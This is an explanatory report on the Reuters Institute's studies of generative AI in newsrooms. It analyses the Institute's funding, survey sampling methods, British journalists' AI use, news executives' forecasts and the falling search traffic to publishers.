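# The Reuters Institute's reports on AI in newsrooms and fact-checking

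## What the Reuters Institute is and what it has published on AI

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism is a research centre at the University of Oxford. Its staff study how journalists work, how news organisations fund themselves and how people in different countries get their news. They also run fellowships and leadership courses for working journalists. The Institute opened in November 2006 and grew out of a fellowship programme that began in 1983. The Institute says it belongs to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. It answers to the head of that department and to a steering committee with a majority of university members. It is named after its core funder, the Thomson Reuters Foundation, and is not part of the Reuters news agency.

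Much of the Institute's recent work concerns generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Most of the generative AI products it studies use a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. In its surveys of the public, the Institute distinguishes between two ways people encounter LLMs. An AI chatbot is a standalone conversational product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which a person opens on purpose. An AI search summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine places above or among its results, as Google does with its AI Overviews, and people see it whether or not they wanted it.

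Two teams at the Institute publish on these subjects, and their work looks similar on the website. The research team produces reports with a stated method, while the editorial team, made up of journalists, writes articles based on interviews and events. These articles can be accurate and useful, but they rarely provide enough evidence to support a percentage. According to the Reuters Institute's *How 2025 shaped journalism* (2025), the researchers produced eight reports, two factsheets and several peer-reviewed papers that year, on AI and many other topics, and the journalists published more than a hundred articles.

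### Who pays for the research

The Thomson Reuters Foundation has given the Reuters Institute £8.1 million in core funding since 2006 and is the only funder with a role in its governance, but it is no longer the biggest contributor. The Institute groups its funders by the size of their contributions. For the academic year 2024–25, when turnover was about £3.9 million, it put the foundation in the £200,000 to £500,000 bracket, along with YouTube, which Google owns. The Google News Initiative, Google's programme of support for journalism, was the only funder in the top bracket, for contributions of more than £1 million. Together, Google and YouTube supplied at least £1.2 million, around 30% of turnover.

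Google's grant, which began in 2015, supports the *Digital News Report*, the Institute's yearly international survey of news habits, as well as a related research project. The latest extension, which the Institute announced in *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*, was worth $2.07 million and ran to August 2026. Eighteen other sponsors backed the 2025 edition of the report, including the BBC, the Japanese broadcaster NHK and the British media regulator Ofcom. The Google News Initiative was again the main sponsor of the *Digital News Report 2026*.

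Google also helped fund *Trends and Predictions 2026*, the latest of the Institute's yearly reports on what news executives expect. The Institute disclosed this, and Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, mentioned the disclosure alongside Google's heavy investment in AI search and generative tools.

The National Center for AI in Society, in Denmark, funded the six-country survey reported in *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025). The survey is part of a wider project, AI and the Future of News, which receives core funding from the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The Reuters Institute says the Reuters news agency provided the project's seed money.

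The Institute's funding matters because Google, one of its funders, has a commercial stake in some of the survey findings. Publishers depend on referral traffic, meaning visits that come through links on search engines, social platforms or chatbots. If people read Google's summary and go no further, the publisher loses the visit. The Institute surveys people on how often they see such summaries, whether they trust them and whether they click through.

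Nothing in the funding record suggests that Google has a say in the results. University committees review the Institute's major funders, and its researchers work under Oxford's rules on research integrity and conflicts of interest. The report by Simon and colleagues, which has a chapter on AI search answers, names the Danish centre, not Google, as its funder. Several other sponsors are news organisations, whose interests here often conflict with Google's. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, such as over which subjects get a large annual survey and which get none. It seems reasonable to treat the survey figures as honest measurements, but to want outside evidence wherever Google's own products are at issue.

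### The conference of 17 March 2026

More than 3,000 people signed up for *AI and the Future of News 2026*, the Institute's second yearly conference on the subject. (The number who attended or watched may well have been lower.) The day combined presentations by the Institute's researchers with five sessions of discussion. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) is an article that summarises those five:

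- **Coverage of AI.** Journalists from the Pulitzer Center, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Bloomberg discussed how newsrooms report on the technology and the companies that make it.
- **Investigative journalism.** Reporters from Reuters, *The Economist* and the Colonist Report, a small Nigerian outlet, talked about using AI in their own investigations.
- **Fact-checking.** The speakers came from Full Fact in Britain, Maldita in Spain and Aos Fatos in Brazil. Fact-checking here means testing claims already in public circulation and publishing a verdict with the evidence. Many magazines use the same word for checking their own articles before they print them, which is a different job.
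- **Society.** An economist, a professor of law and technology, an ethics researcher and a policy specialist from the Tony Blair Institute argued over regulation and over how fast AI is improving.
- **The *Guardian*.** Chris Moran explained how the newspaper's use of AI has changed over the past few years.

The article is a piece of reporting, not a study. Three members of the editorial team, Marina Adami, Gretel Kahn and Eduardo Suárez, wrote it, and Suárez had also moderated the session on fact-checking. It records what the speakers told an audience, mostly about their own work. The Institute invited them for their experience, and nobody asked them all the same questions. Some had a stake in the subject, because the three fact-checking organisations all build AI tools of the kind their leaders discussed.

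The article's claims are therefore not equally reliable. An editor's report that a newsroom has built a tool is decent evidence that the tool exists, but weak evidence that it works well or that other newsrooms have one. A few of the numbers are counts kept by a speaker's organisation, which are only as reliable as the counting, and much of the rest of the article is opinion.

The Institute has also corrected the article, which originally attributed a remark by Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi of the Colonist Report to Ryan McNeill of Reuters. An editor's note at the foot explains the error, which is small, but anyone who copied the quotation from the first version will have the wrong speaker. Readers can check the wording against the Institute's online videos of each session.

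### The main studies of 2025 and 2026

The research reports provide the numbers. Besides the surveys already introduced, there are three main ones. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) reports a survey of British journalists. Another is a set of interviews on how news organisations govern their use of AI. The third, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), follows up the previous year's six-country survey.

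| Publication | Method | Dates | Sample and countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon and colleagues | Online survey of the public | Fieldwork 5 June to 15 July 2025; published October 2025 | About 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, UK, US |
| *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, Thurman and colleagues | Survey of journalists | Fieldwork August to November 2024; published November 2025 | 1,004 journalists in the UK |
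| *Trends and Predictions 2026* | Survey of news executives | Published January 2026 | Senior news executives, by invitation |
| *Digital News Report 2026*, Reuters Institute | Online survey of the public | Fieldwork mid-January to end of February 2026; published June 2026 | Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets |
| Interviews on AI governance | Interviews | Published August 2026 | Managers in news organisations |
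| *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Reuters Institute | Survey of the public | Published October 2026 | Nine countries: the six of 2025 plus Australia, Finland and Norway |

Thurman and colleagues finished collecting answers in November 2024 and published a year later, so their data on British newsrooms is now two years old. That is a long time for a study of AI use, because the share of the public using generative AI every week nearly doubled between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025 in the six countries that Simon and colleagues surveyed.

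The change from six countries to nine also complicates comparisons between the 2025 and 2026 averages. Simon (2026) gave averages across all nine in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, an article for the American site Nieman Lab. Adding countries can move an average even if nobody has changed their habits, so a fair comparison needs the figures for the six countries surveyed in both years. The averages in the 2025 report also give each country equal weight, so Denmark, with about six million people, counts as much as the United States.

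### Three ways of choosing whom to ask

How far a percentage reaches beyond the people who answered depends on how the researchers found them.

A *representative sample* resembles the group it stands for, such as all journalists in Britain. The surest way to get one is to draw names at random from a complete list, which gives everyone a known chance of selection and lets statisticians calculate a margin of error. With 2,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin is about 2 percentage points either way. Thurman and colleagues describe their 1,004 journalists as a "broadly representative" sample. In a blog post with the same title as the report, *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, Thurman explained why they wanted such a sample. Many earlier studies had interviewed few people. Some of the larger surveys had mostly reached early adopters, and others had mixed up what journalists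 were doing with what they planned to do.

A *quota sample* is another way to achieve the same likeness. The polling company works out how many people of each kind it needs. If 30% of a country's adults are over 60, 600 places in a sample of 2,000 go to people over 60, and the company fills them from a panel of volunteers. If only 500 people over 60 answer, it can count each one as 1.2 people, which pollsters call weighting. YouGov, the polling company that ran both the 2025 survey on generative AI and the *Digital News Report 2026*, used this method. For the 2025 survey, it set quotas for age group, gender, region and political leaning.

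Quotas make the sample match the country only on the traits they cover. People who volunteer for online panels tend to be more educated and more politically active than the general population, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, and people who are not online are left out entirely. This probably matters more for questions about AI than for most, since people who fill in online questionnaires are already comfortable with screens. The usual margin of error does not apply because respondents are not chosen at random, so the Institute's researchers generally treat a difference of 2 points or less as too small to mean anything.

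Online samples leave out people without internet access, which matters more in some countries than in others. The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* for the *Digital News Report 2026* puts internet access above 95% in most of Northern and Western Europe, where an online sample comes close to the whole population. Access is 78% in South Africa and 70% in India. In those two countries, and in Kenya and Nigeria, the sample represents only younger English-speakers, so the report's figures for India, for example, don't describe Indians in general.

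Organisers choose the members of an *invited panel* for what they know or the post they hold, not to represent a wider group. The Institute did this for its conference, and again when it asked 17 experts to forecast how AI would reshape the news in 2026. *Reuters Institute*, an article from the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD Lab, describes that exercise. If 12 of the 17 agreed on something, it would be a mistake to report this as "71% of experts". Such panels are still useful, because an executive may know about a plan that no survey of the public could reveal, and a specialist may see a problem before it is common enough to measure.

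All these surveys also rely on self-reports, meaning what respondents say they do or think rather than observed behaviour, and better sampling would not fix that weakness. To answer a question about clicking on links in AI search summaries, a person has to remember the searches and to have noticed that AI wrote the summary. Some people also give the answer they think sounds better. The Institute's researchers accept that some of their results will not match data from web tracking, which records the pages people open.

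## What UK journalists say they do with AI

In the autumn of 2024, Thurman and colleagues asked the same group of British journalists two differently worded questions about their use of AI. The answers to one suggest that 56% use AI for work at least once a week, and the answers to the other suggest that 34% do. The report puts the 56% figure first in its list of findings, but readers have to add up numbers in a footnote to get the 34%.

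### How the researchers found their journalists

Britain has no official register of journalists, so Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri began with Roxhill, a database of journalists and media outlets. After removing duplicates and shared addresses such as news desks, they had 40,040 names, including correspondents abroad who work for UK outlets. They estimated from census figures that there are about 68,000 such journalists, so the list covered a little under 60% of them. They picked 18,263 people from the list at random, emailed each of them up to ten times, and looked up everyone who replied. To stay in the sample, a person had to work for a news outlet with a British base and audience, and either earn half their income from journalism or do it for at least 18 hours a week. Fletcher and the Reuters Institute analysed the data but did not work on the sampling or the questionnaire.

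The 1,004 who remained make up 5.5% of those invited. The real response rate was probably a bit higher, because a quarter to a third of the emails in a typical round bounced. The margin of error is 3 points for some questions and up to 6 for others that fewer people answered. It covers only random sampling error, not any difference in AI use between the journalists who answered and those who didn't. Journalists with no interest in AI have little reason to finish a long questionnaire about it, so the survey may overstate how much journalists use it.

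Compared with the 2021 census for England and Wales, the sample has more men (55% against 48%) and more people aged 40 or over (70% against 53%). Thurman and colleagues attribute this partly to their rule on hours and income, which may have excluded younger part-timers, and partly to men's greater readiness to use AI. They describe no weighting to correct for it, but weighting by age or gender would have made little difference. Giving each age group its census share raises the 34% figure to about 35%, and doing the same for gender lowers it by less than half a point. A surplus of people who are keen on AI would matter more, but the census can't show whether the sample has one.

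### What counted as AI, and what they used it for

The questionnaire defined AI as the automation of tasks or decisions that used to require human intelligence, and gave machine learning, natural language generation and rule-based automation as examples. Rule-based automation is software that follows instructions a person wrote in advance, such as a template that turns football scores into a two-line match report. It doesn't learn from data, and newsrooms had it long before ChatGPT. A reporter who uses an app to transcribe interviews every week also counts as a weekly AI user, even if they have never opened a chatbot. This definition is reasonable for studying automation in journalism, but it means the 56% figure isn't specific to generative AI and shouldn't be compared with figures that are.

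The journalists most commonly used AI to transcribe or caption recordings (49% at least once a month), translate (33%) and check grammar or copy-edit (30%). Copy-editing was the most common daily use, at 14%, compared with 8% for transcription. Fewer used AI for work closer to reporting. At least once a month, 22% used it for story research, 16% to come up with ideas, 16% to write parts of articles such as headlines, and 10% to write first drafts. Only 2% used it to make video.

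Thurman and colleagues suggest that journalists use AI most for language tasks because its mistakes matter less there than in breaking news, for example. That seems right for transcripts, which reporters can check against the recording, though an error they miss could still lead to a misquotation.

The 12% who used AI at least monthly for "fact-checking/verification/source assessment" include reporters checking their own sources before publication, as well as any who check public claims. The 10% for first drafts is a share of journalists, not of articles, so it doesn't measure how much AI text reaches readers. Measuring that requires a study of published articles, such as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

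The researchers also asked journalists what uses of AI, other than their own, they had noticed at their main outlet. Story research ranked fourth among the journalists' own uses but only eighth among those they had noticed. Thurman and colleagues suggest this may be because some journalists would rather not tell coworkers that they use AI for story research. If so, editors who judge AI use by what they see will underestimate it.

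### Why one survey gave two answers

The researchers first asked journalists a general question, "How frequently do you personally work with AI in your journalistic tasks?" Later they asked how often the journalists worked with AI on each of 31 listed tasks. They then took the highest frequency each journalist gave for any task as that person's frequency of AI use.

| How often | General question | At least one of 31 tasks |
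|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11% | 27% |
| 1–4 times a week | 23% | 29% |
| 1–3 times a month | 16% | 16% |
| Less than once a month | 15% | 11% |
| Never | 36% | 16% |

The gap can't be due to people dropping out. Of the 1,004 respondents, 949 answered the second question, and even if the other 55 had all been non-users, weekly use would still have been 53%.

Thurman and colleagues think the list helped people remember. Someone who hears "AI" may think of ChatGPT and answer "never", then see "transcription/captioning" on the list and realise that they use it every week. A person needs only one weekly task out of 31 to count as a weekly user, so adding tasks to the list can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Some people may also over-report, because they have to guess whether a spellchecker or a search tool has AI in it. Given how broadly the questionnaire defined AI, 56% is probably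 closer to the truth than 34%, but the difference between the two figures is not purely a correction for forgotten uses.

The 56% figure is the better measure of how far AI software has spread into journalists' work, while 34% better reflects how many journalists think of AI as a regular part of their work. The 34% figure is also fairer to compare with other surveys that ask a single question without a list. An editor deciding what training to offer would learn more from the figures for individual tasks than from either.

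Mixing the two makes the breakdowns by age, gender and job misleading, because they all use the general question. On that question, 43% of business journalists use AI weekly, compared with 34% of all journalists. But the report's key findings give the 43% a little below the 56% for all journalists, which comes from the other question, so a reader could easily conclude that business journalists use AI less than average.

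### Who uses AI more

Asked about AI use in general, 36% of men and 30% of women said they used it at least weekly. Among journalists under 30 it was 42%, against 29% of those aged 50 and over, but only 82 people in the sample were under 30, so that figure could be out by about 11 points either way. The gap between business and lifestyle journalists was wider than those by sex or age, at 43% against 21%. Thurman and colleagues link this to the amount of data and the tight deadlines in business reporting.

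Senior journalists also used AI more often. Of those with authority over long-term decisions about their organisation, 18% used it daily, compared with 6% of those with limited editorial responsibility. Some senior people are responsible for promoting AI, and some may use it for planning and analysis, where house rules are looser than for published copy. The people who decide on AI policy therefore have more personal experience of AI than most of those who have to follow the policy.

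Journalists who work in more formats use AI more. Of those producing in only one format, such as text, 48% used it at least monthly, compared with 62% of those producing in five or more. AI may be helping journalists cover more formats, or those with too many to cover may be turning to it for relief. Freelancers used AI about as often as staff after the researchers controlled for age and gender, presumably because anyone can now open a chatbot account.

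### Frequent users and low-level work

The survey does not support the long-standing prediction that AI would take over journalism's routine chores and leave more time for the interesting parts. Of the journalists who used AI daily, 59% said they spent too much time on low-level tasks such as cleaning data and transcribing, compared with 37% of those who never used it.

One explanation is that AI creates extra work, such as writing prompts, tidying data and checking output. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election, cites several earlier studies in which journalists had taken on new tasks monitoring and checking AI systems. In a survey of 730 Swiss media professionals, described in the University of Zurich's *Clear Majority of Swiss Media Professionals Use AI Tools*, 18% said they lacked the time to check AI-generated information carefully.

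The causation could also run the other way. A reporter with hours of recordings to type up has more reason to try a transcription tool than a columnist does, so people with a lot of drudgery would become frequent users even if the tools worked perfectly. AI may even have reduced their drudgery. A reporter who went from ten hours of transcribing a week to five, and still thinks five is too many, would appear in the survey as a frequent AI user who is unhappy with low-level work. A third factor may also explain both answers, since a job that involves a lot of data could lead to both more AI use and more data to clean.

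All of these explanations would produce the same pattern in a survey that asks each person once. Telling them apart would require surveying the same journalists before and after they started using AI, or an experiment that gave the tools to a random selection of reporters. Thurman and colleagues say their data cannot settle the question. They did find that journalists who use AI frequently are more likely to complain about drudgery, which makes it harder to promote AI as a cure for it.

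The evidence that AI users are missing out on complex and creative work is thin. Non-users were the most content, with 66% saying they did about the right amount of it, against 55% of daily users. But the share who wanted more was almost the same in both groups, at 29% of non-users and 31% of daily users. Most of the difference comes from people who said they did too much, 6% of non-users and 13% of daily users. Only 96 daily users answered, so that 13% is about a dozen people.

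*The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (Spilsbury, 2026) reports a more positive view, based on interviews with 14 journalists and editors at leading UK news organisations for the NCTJ, a journalism training body. They said that AI had improved jobs by removing administrative tasks and making room for more rewarding ones. Both findings can be true, since an editor may see the hours saved while a reporter notices the chores that are left. The interviewees are also likely to be more favourable than the profession as a whole, because they work for large organisations and some are in charge of bringing AI in.

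### A threat more than an opportunity

In Thurman and colleagues' survey, 62% of the journalists saw AI as a threat to journalism to a large or very large extent, while only 15% saw it as an opportunity to the same extent. The journalists answered separate questions about threat and opportunity, and just 5% saw AI as both a large threat and a large opportunity. Another 29% saw it as neither.

Age and gender made little difference to how journalists saw AI, but how often they used it made a large difference. Among daily users, 45% saw a large opportunity and 48% a large threat, compared with 5% and 68% among those who never used AI. Thurman and colleagues take this as evidence of "the importance of technology use for shaping attitudes". They are less careful here than they were about job satisfaction, although the same limits apply to a survey that asked everybody once. Trying AI may well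 make people like it, but people who already like it are also more likely to try it.

When asked about seven possible ethical consequences of AI, 60% of the journalists were "extremely concerned" about damage to public trust in journalism, 57% about accuracy and 54% about originality. Accidental exposure of personal data came last, at 25%. Journalists who did better on a short true-or-false quiz about AI were somewhat more concerned, but also more likely to see a large opportunity, so ignorance of the technology doesn't fully explain the pessimism.

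### Training, guidelines and the size of the employer

About a third of the journalists (32%) said their news organisation offered training in AI, and 60% said their main outlet had AI guidelines on at least one of six issues. The guidelines most often covered human oversight (44%), including keeping a "human in the loop" to check or approve AI output before it is used or published. They least often covered bias and fairness (27%). These percentages exclude journalists who answered "don't know". They also count journalists rather than newsrooms, so employers with more staff in the sample have more influence on the results.

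The sharpest divide is between outlets owned by media conglomerates and independent outlets. Half of the journalists at conglomerates had access to training in AI, compared with 14% at independents. Among those who knew what kind of tools their outlet used, 61% at conglomerates said at least some were built in-house, compared with about 25% at independents. AI use differed much less, with 63% at conglomerates and 57% at independents reporting at least some AI in newsroom processes.

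A press release from LMU Munich, the university of two of the report's authors, calls this a "growing gap". One survey can show that a gap exists, but not whether it is growing.

### What has changed since 2024

Newer evidence on the UK alone is mostly qualitative. The 14 people Spilsbury interviewed all reported some use of AI, and they described individual journalists adopting it faster than their newsrooms. Some managers introduced formal arrangements because staff were already using the tools on their own. Most journalists had taught themselves, though newsrooms had added some training. No interviewee said that AI had directly reduced the number of journalists so far, though none would rule it out in future.

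The big new surveys are international, and several come from companies that serve the public relations industry. The share of journalists who told one such company, Cision, that they didn't use AI fell from 33% to 21% in a year (Abramo, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*, 2026). Cision reached its 1,899 respondents through its own media database and press-release network, so they are journalists who already deal with PR firms (Radio Ink, *Cuts Nearly Match Misinformation as Journalists’ Top Challenge*, 2026). Muck Rack, another company serving the industry, found that the share using none of the AI tools on its list had fallen from 23% to 18% (Media Minute, *Tool Of The Trade*, 2026).

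A smaller survey has a more clearly defined population, the 917 accredited journalists in Brussels. The Council of the European Union invited all of them to take part in February 2026, and 143 did. Only 7% of respondents used no AI tools, according to the Council's *Live from Brussels II*. In Flanders, a yearly survey by Artevelde University of Applied Sciences included 189 journalists in 2025, and one in five rarely or never used generative AI, according to Belga's *More than half of Flemish media professionals use AI tools daily* (2025).

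| Survey | Who answered | What the question counted | Not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurman and colleagues, 2024 | 1,004 UK journalists | AI use in general | 36% never |
| Thurman and colleagues, 2024 | 949 of the same people | AI use on any of 31 tasks | 16% never |
| University of Zurich | 730 Swiss media professionals | AI tools in everyday work | 13% never |
| Belga, 2025 | 189 Flemish journalists | Generative AI | About 20% rarely or never |
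| Abramo, 2026 | 1,899 journalists in 19 markets | AI tools | 21% |
| Media Minute, 2026 | Journalists surveyed by Muck Rack | Any AI tool on a list | 18% |
| Council of the European Union, 2026 | 143 Brussels correspondents | AI tools for any task on a list | 7% |

The last column is not a reliable history of adoption. The two British figures come from the same people in the same survey, yet they differ by 20 points, which is more than most of the gaps between the 2024 and 2026 figures. By the list method, the share of non-users in Britain in 2024 was already slightly lower than the share Muck Rack found in 2026.

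Comparisons within a single survey series are safer. The share of respondents not using AI fell by 12 percentage points in Cision's series and by 5 in Muck Rack's. In the Flemish series, the share of media professionals using generative AI daily rose from one in five to more than half in a year, although most of them work in communications or design, where use is higher than in newsrooms. Journalists' use of AI has therefore almost certainly risen since Thurman and colleagues did their fieldwork, but these surveys don't show by how much in Britain.

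What journalists use AI for may also have changed. In Britain in 2024, transcription was by far the most common use. In Cision's 2026 survey, the most common uses were brainstorming angles and questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcribing or summarising interviews and audio (41%). Transcription and translation were still the most common uses among the Brussels correspondents (83%), as one would expect in a city where people work in two dozen languages, but 57% also used AI for research and summarising. Only 21% used it for writing and editing. The Swiss researchers also found that journalists rarely used AI to generate text, images or video in their daily work. The use of AI for research and ideas seems to have grown faster than its use for writing, though the categories differ too much between surveys to be sure.

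Overwork may be part of the reason. Radio Ink reports that 49% of Cision's respondents named shrinking budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads as a top challenge, up from 29% a year before. That fits with overstretched journalists turning to AI for relief, and is some reason to doubt that AI alone explains British journalists' complaints about low-level work.

Progress on training and rules has been less even. Belga reports a sharp fall since 2024 in the share of Flemish media professionals whose organisation has no AI guidelines. But just under a third of the Swiss respondents did not know that their own company or newsroom had issued any. The European Federation of Journalists' *Study on AI and work in the media sector* (2026) reports that 64.5% of journalists wanted training or workshops. That figure should carry very little weight, because the study gives no number of respondents and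 its percentages of 64.5, 90.3 and 93.5 are what 20, 28 and 29 people out of 31 would produce.

There is little sign so far that journalists grow more positive about AI as they use it more, a possibility raised by Thurman and colleagues. In Flanders, both AI use and ethical unease rose between 2024 and 2025, and nine in ten journalists reported concerns. In the Swiss survey, 70% feared that AI could undermine public trust in the media. *Journalist*innenbarometer* (2026), a survey of 579 journalists, nearly all in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found that 72% expected AI to undermine the credibility of journalism in the long run. In Brussels, 93% of the correspondents who answered use AI tools, but 60% disagreed that AI improves the quality of news.

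## What news executives and invited experts expect

Every winter Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the Reuters Institute, asks people who run news organisations what they expect from the year ahead. *Trends and Predictions 2026* is based on answers from 280 of them in 51 countries, collected in November and December 2025. Press Gazette counts 64 editors-in-chief, 64 chief executives or managing directors and 51 heads of digital or innovation among them, which leaves about a hundred in other posts. There were five or six people per country on average, too few to compare most countries.

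An invited panel like this is a good source on plans and priorities. It is a much weaker source on how common a practice is, because the organisations the Institute knows well enough to invite are probably larger and more digital than most. It also can't show whether a practice works, because an executive who says an AI project is going well may be the person who chose and funded it.

### What the leaders plan to do with AI

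Only 38% of the leaders were confident about the prospects for journalism in 2026, down 22 percentage points from four years earlier. The panel changes from year to year, so a different mix of people could account for some of that fall, but probably not all of it. The previous edition, Newman and Cherubini's *Trends and Predictions 2025*, drew on 326 leaders, also in 51 countries.

Despite their pessimism about journalism, almost all respondents (97%) considered AI important for back-end automation, which covers work that readers never see, such as tagging articles and transcribing interviews. Most also considered it important for newsgathering (82%) and for coding and product development (81%). Three-quarters expected a large or very large effect on the industry from AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one.

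These figures measure enthusiasm better than activity. When 97% of a panel call something important, readers can't easily tell which newsrooms have rebuilt their publishing systems and which have bought a transcription app. The leaders were more divided about the results of their own AI projects, which 44% called promising so far and 42% called limited.

About two-thirds of executives said AI had not led them to cut any jobs, and 16% said they had cut staff slightly. This fits with Spilsbury's interviews in Britain, where nobody directly blamed AI for a smaller newsroom. But executives might be reluctant to attribute redundancies to AI, and a post left unfilled may not count as a cut.

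News executives had modest hopes for licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles. A fifth expected substantial income, about half expected a minor contribution and another fifth expected nothing. If they are right, most publishers can't count on licensing income to make up for any readers they lose to AI search summaries.

### The forecast for search traffic

On average, the leaders expected traffic from search engines to fall by 43% within three years, by about the end of 2028. That is equivalent to a steady decline of roughly 17% a year.

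Newman's report presented this forecast alongside data from Chartbeat, which counts visits to its clients' websites. In the year to November 2025, referrals to those sites fell by 33% from Google search and by 21% from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. Facebook referrals rose by 9%. The leaders were therefore predicting that publishers would lose only a little more traffic over the next three years than they had in the previous one.

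The 33% may overstate the underlying trend, because November 2024 was the month of a US presidential election. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, chart total US traffic to top news sites using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, and that traffic peaks in the same month. But Silberman, in *Benchmark update*, reports a similar drop over a different period, with search traffic falling 36% during 2025 across hundreds of websites in data from Piano, which sells software to publishers.

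Chartbeat's own report, *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), gives a yearly fall in search traffic of 22%, smaller than the 33%. The two figures don't contradict each other if the 22% compares the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024, as the report's remarks about elections suggest. A decline that speeds up during a year looks smaller in the yearly average than in the last month.

Newer figures, also from Chartbeat, show the decline getting faster. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, reports on Google referrals to hundreds of publishers up to July 2026 and describes the fall as twice as steep as the year before. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, continues to September with a different measure, the share of all pageviews that come from search. The declines vary widely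 by publisher size, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends and Predictions 2026* | Google search referrals, Chartbeat clients | Year to November 2025 | −33% |
| Silberman | Search traffic, hundreds of sites in Piano's data | January to December 2025 | −36% |
| Chartbeat | Search traffic, Chartbeat clients | Probably 2025 against 2024 | −22% |
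| Axios | Search referrals, Chartbeat clients | Two years to early 2026 | −60% small, −47% medium, −22% large publishers |
| Abu-Fadel | Google search referrals, hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Rijo | Search's share of North American pageviews | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | From 21% to 12% |

The last row needs some care. As Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, points out, a smaller share does not by itself show that search sent fewer readers. If people click on more pages once they are on a site, the share from search goes down even when the number of searchers stays the same. But Rijo also reports that overall traffic held. If that was true in North America, a drop from 21% to 12% of the same total means 43% fewer pageviews from search. That is the leaders' three-year forecast, reached in a single year.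 (Both percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 47%.)

Search referrals are falling much faster than forecast. If the 40% fall came at a steady rate over the twelve months to July 2026, referrals would have dropped by more than a quarter between the end of Newman's survey and July. A further fall of 20–25% by the end of 2028 would then bring the decline since the survey to the forecast 43%. The decline could still slow, because people who search Google for a newspaper by name will probably keep clicking through to it, and they may make up a growing share of the searchers who are left.

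The answer also depends on the publisher's size. Axios counts publishers with 10,000 to 100,000 pageviews a day as medium-sized and those with more as large. A large publisher that lost 22% of its search traffic in two years would, at the same rate, lose about 31% in three. If the leaders were thinking of their own sites, and most of those are large, 43% was a fairly pessimistic guess. The figures by size are also hard to reconcile with a 33% fall across the network in one year, since large sites presumably supply most of the visits. Perhaps Chartbeat averaged the sites' declines instead of adding up their traffic, or used different groups of sites for the two calculations.

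The Chartbeat figures cover only Chartbeat's clients. There are thousands of them worldwide, according to Axios, but publishers that pay for detailed analytics may be better at winning readers than those that don't.

### What losing search visits costs

Overall traffic has fallen less than traffic from search. Chartbeat put the overall drop at 6% and called it normal for a year with fewer big elections. In Piano's data for 2025, Silberman found a 9% fall in audience and a 16% fall in revenue, both much smaller than the fall in search.

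Other routes have made up some of the difference. Direct, internal and "dark social" traffic all grew, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). Dark social traffic comes from links that people share privately, for instance in messaging apps. Internal traffic comes from readers moving between pages of the same site, so its growth adds pageviews but no new readers, and a steady total can hide a fall in first-time readers. Axios reports that visits from chatbots are nowhere near enough to offset the losses.

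Total visits to the biggest American news sites have also fallen. Flynn and Fischer chart Similarweb estimates that drop 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Starting from an election month exaggerates the decline, but it is still hard to reconcile with Chartbeat's reassurance.

None of these counts shows why search traffic fell. Newman reported that publishers of lifestyle and utility content, such as weather, TV guides and horoscopes, were more likely to have seen declines, and linked this to the AI summaries that Google began putting above its results in 2024. This is plausible, because a one-line answer can replace a weather page more easily than an investigation. But changes in Google's ranking, a quieter news year and people taking their questions to chatbots could all have contributed. Separating these causes would take an experiment, or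 data on what people saw before they decided not to click.

### A survey of 448 newsrooms

*Trends and Predictions* records what leaders hope to do. A larger survey a few months later, *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026), covered what their newsrooms had in place. It collected answers from 448 newsrooms in 86 countries between 19 March and 24 April 2026. FT Strategies, the *Financial Times*'s consultancy, produced the study with WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers.

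The two organisations recruited respondents, mostly editors and executives, by email, on LinkedIn and by direct invitation. Of these respondents, 43% were from Europe, and the median newsroom had 50 full-time staff. The sample still consists of volunteers, but it includes more of the less prominent parts of the industry than a panel of well-known names would.

Its most quoted finding on AI is that 57% have no AI representation in the newsroom. That figure combines the 34% of cases where nobody was in charge of AI with the 23% where somebody was, but at executive level, outside the newsroom. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* repeats the 57% as the share with no AI representation "in their organisations", which is wrong for the second group, since a publisher whose chief technology officer runs its AI programme does have representation.

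Another 22% had AI roles embedded in the editorial team, and 46% of these said that both AI use and AI literacy were widespread in their newsroom. Newsrooms with no AI representation had the lowest levels of both. Lambertini and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that newsrooms would benefit from embedding such roles. They may be right, but a newsroom that is already keen on AI is also more likely to appoint an AI editor. The person judging how widespread AI literacy was was also usually a manager, who may have created the post.

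Time saved was the most common measure of success for AI, cited by 42% of newsrooms. This figure does not show whether newsrooms saved any time or how they used it. Thurman and colleagues found that frequent AI users in Britain complain more about low-level work, which is a reason to measure both the time saved and how it is used.

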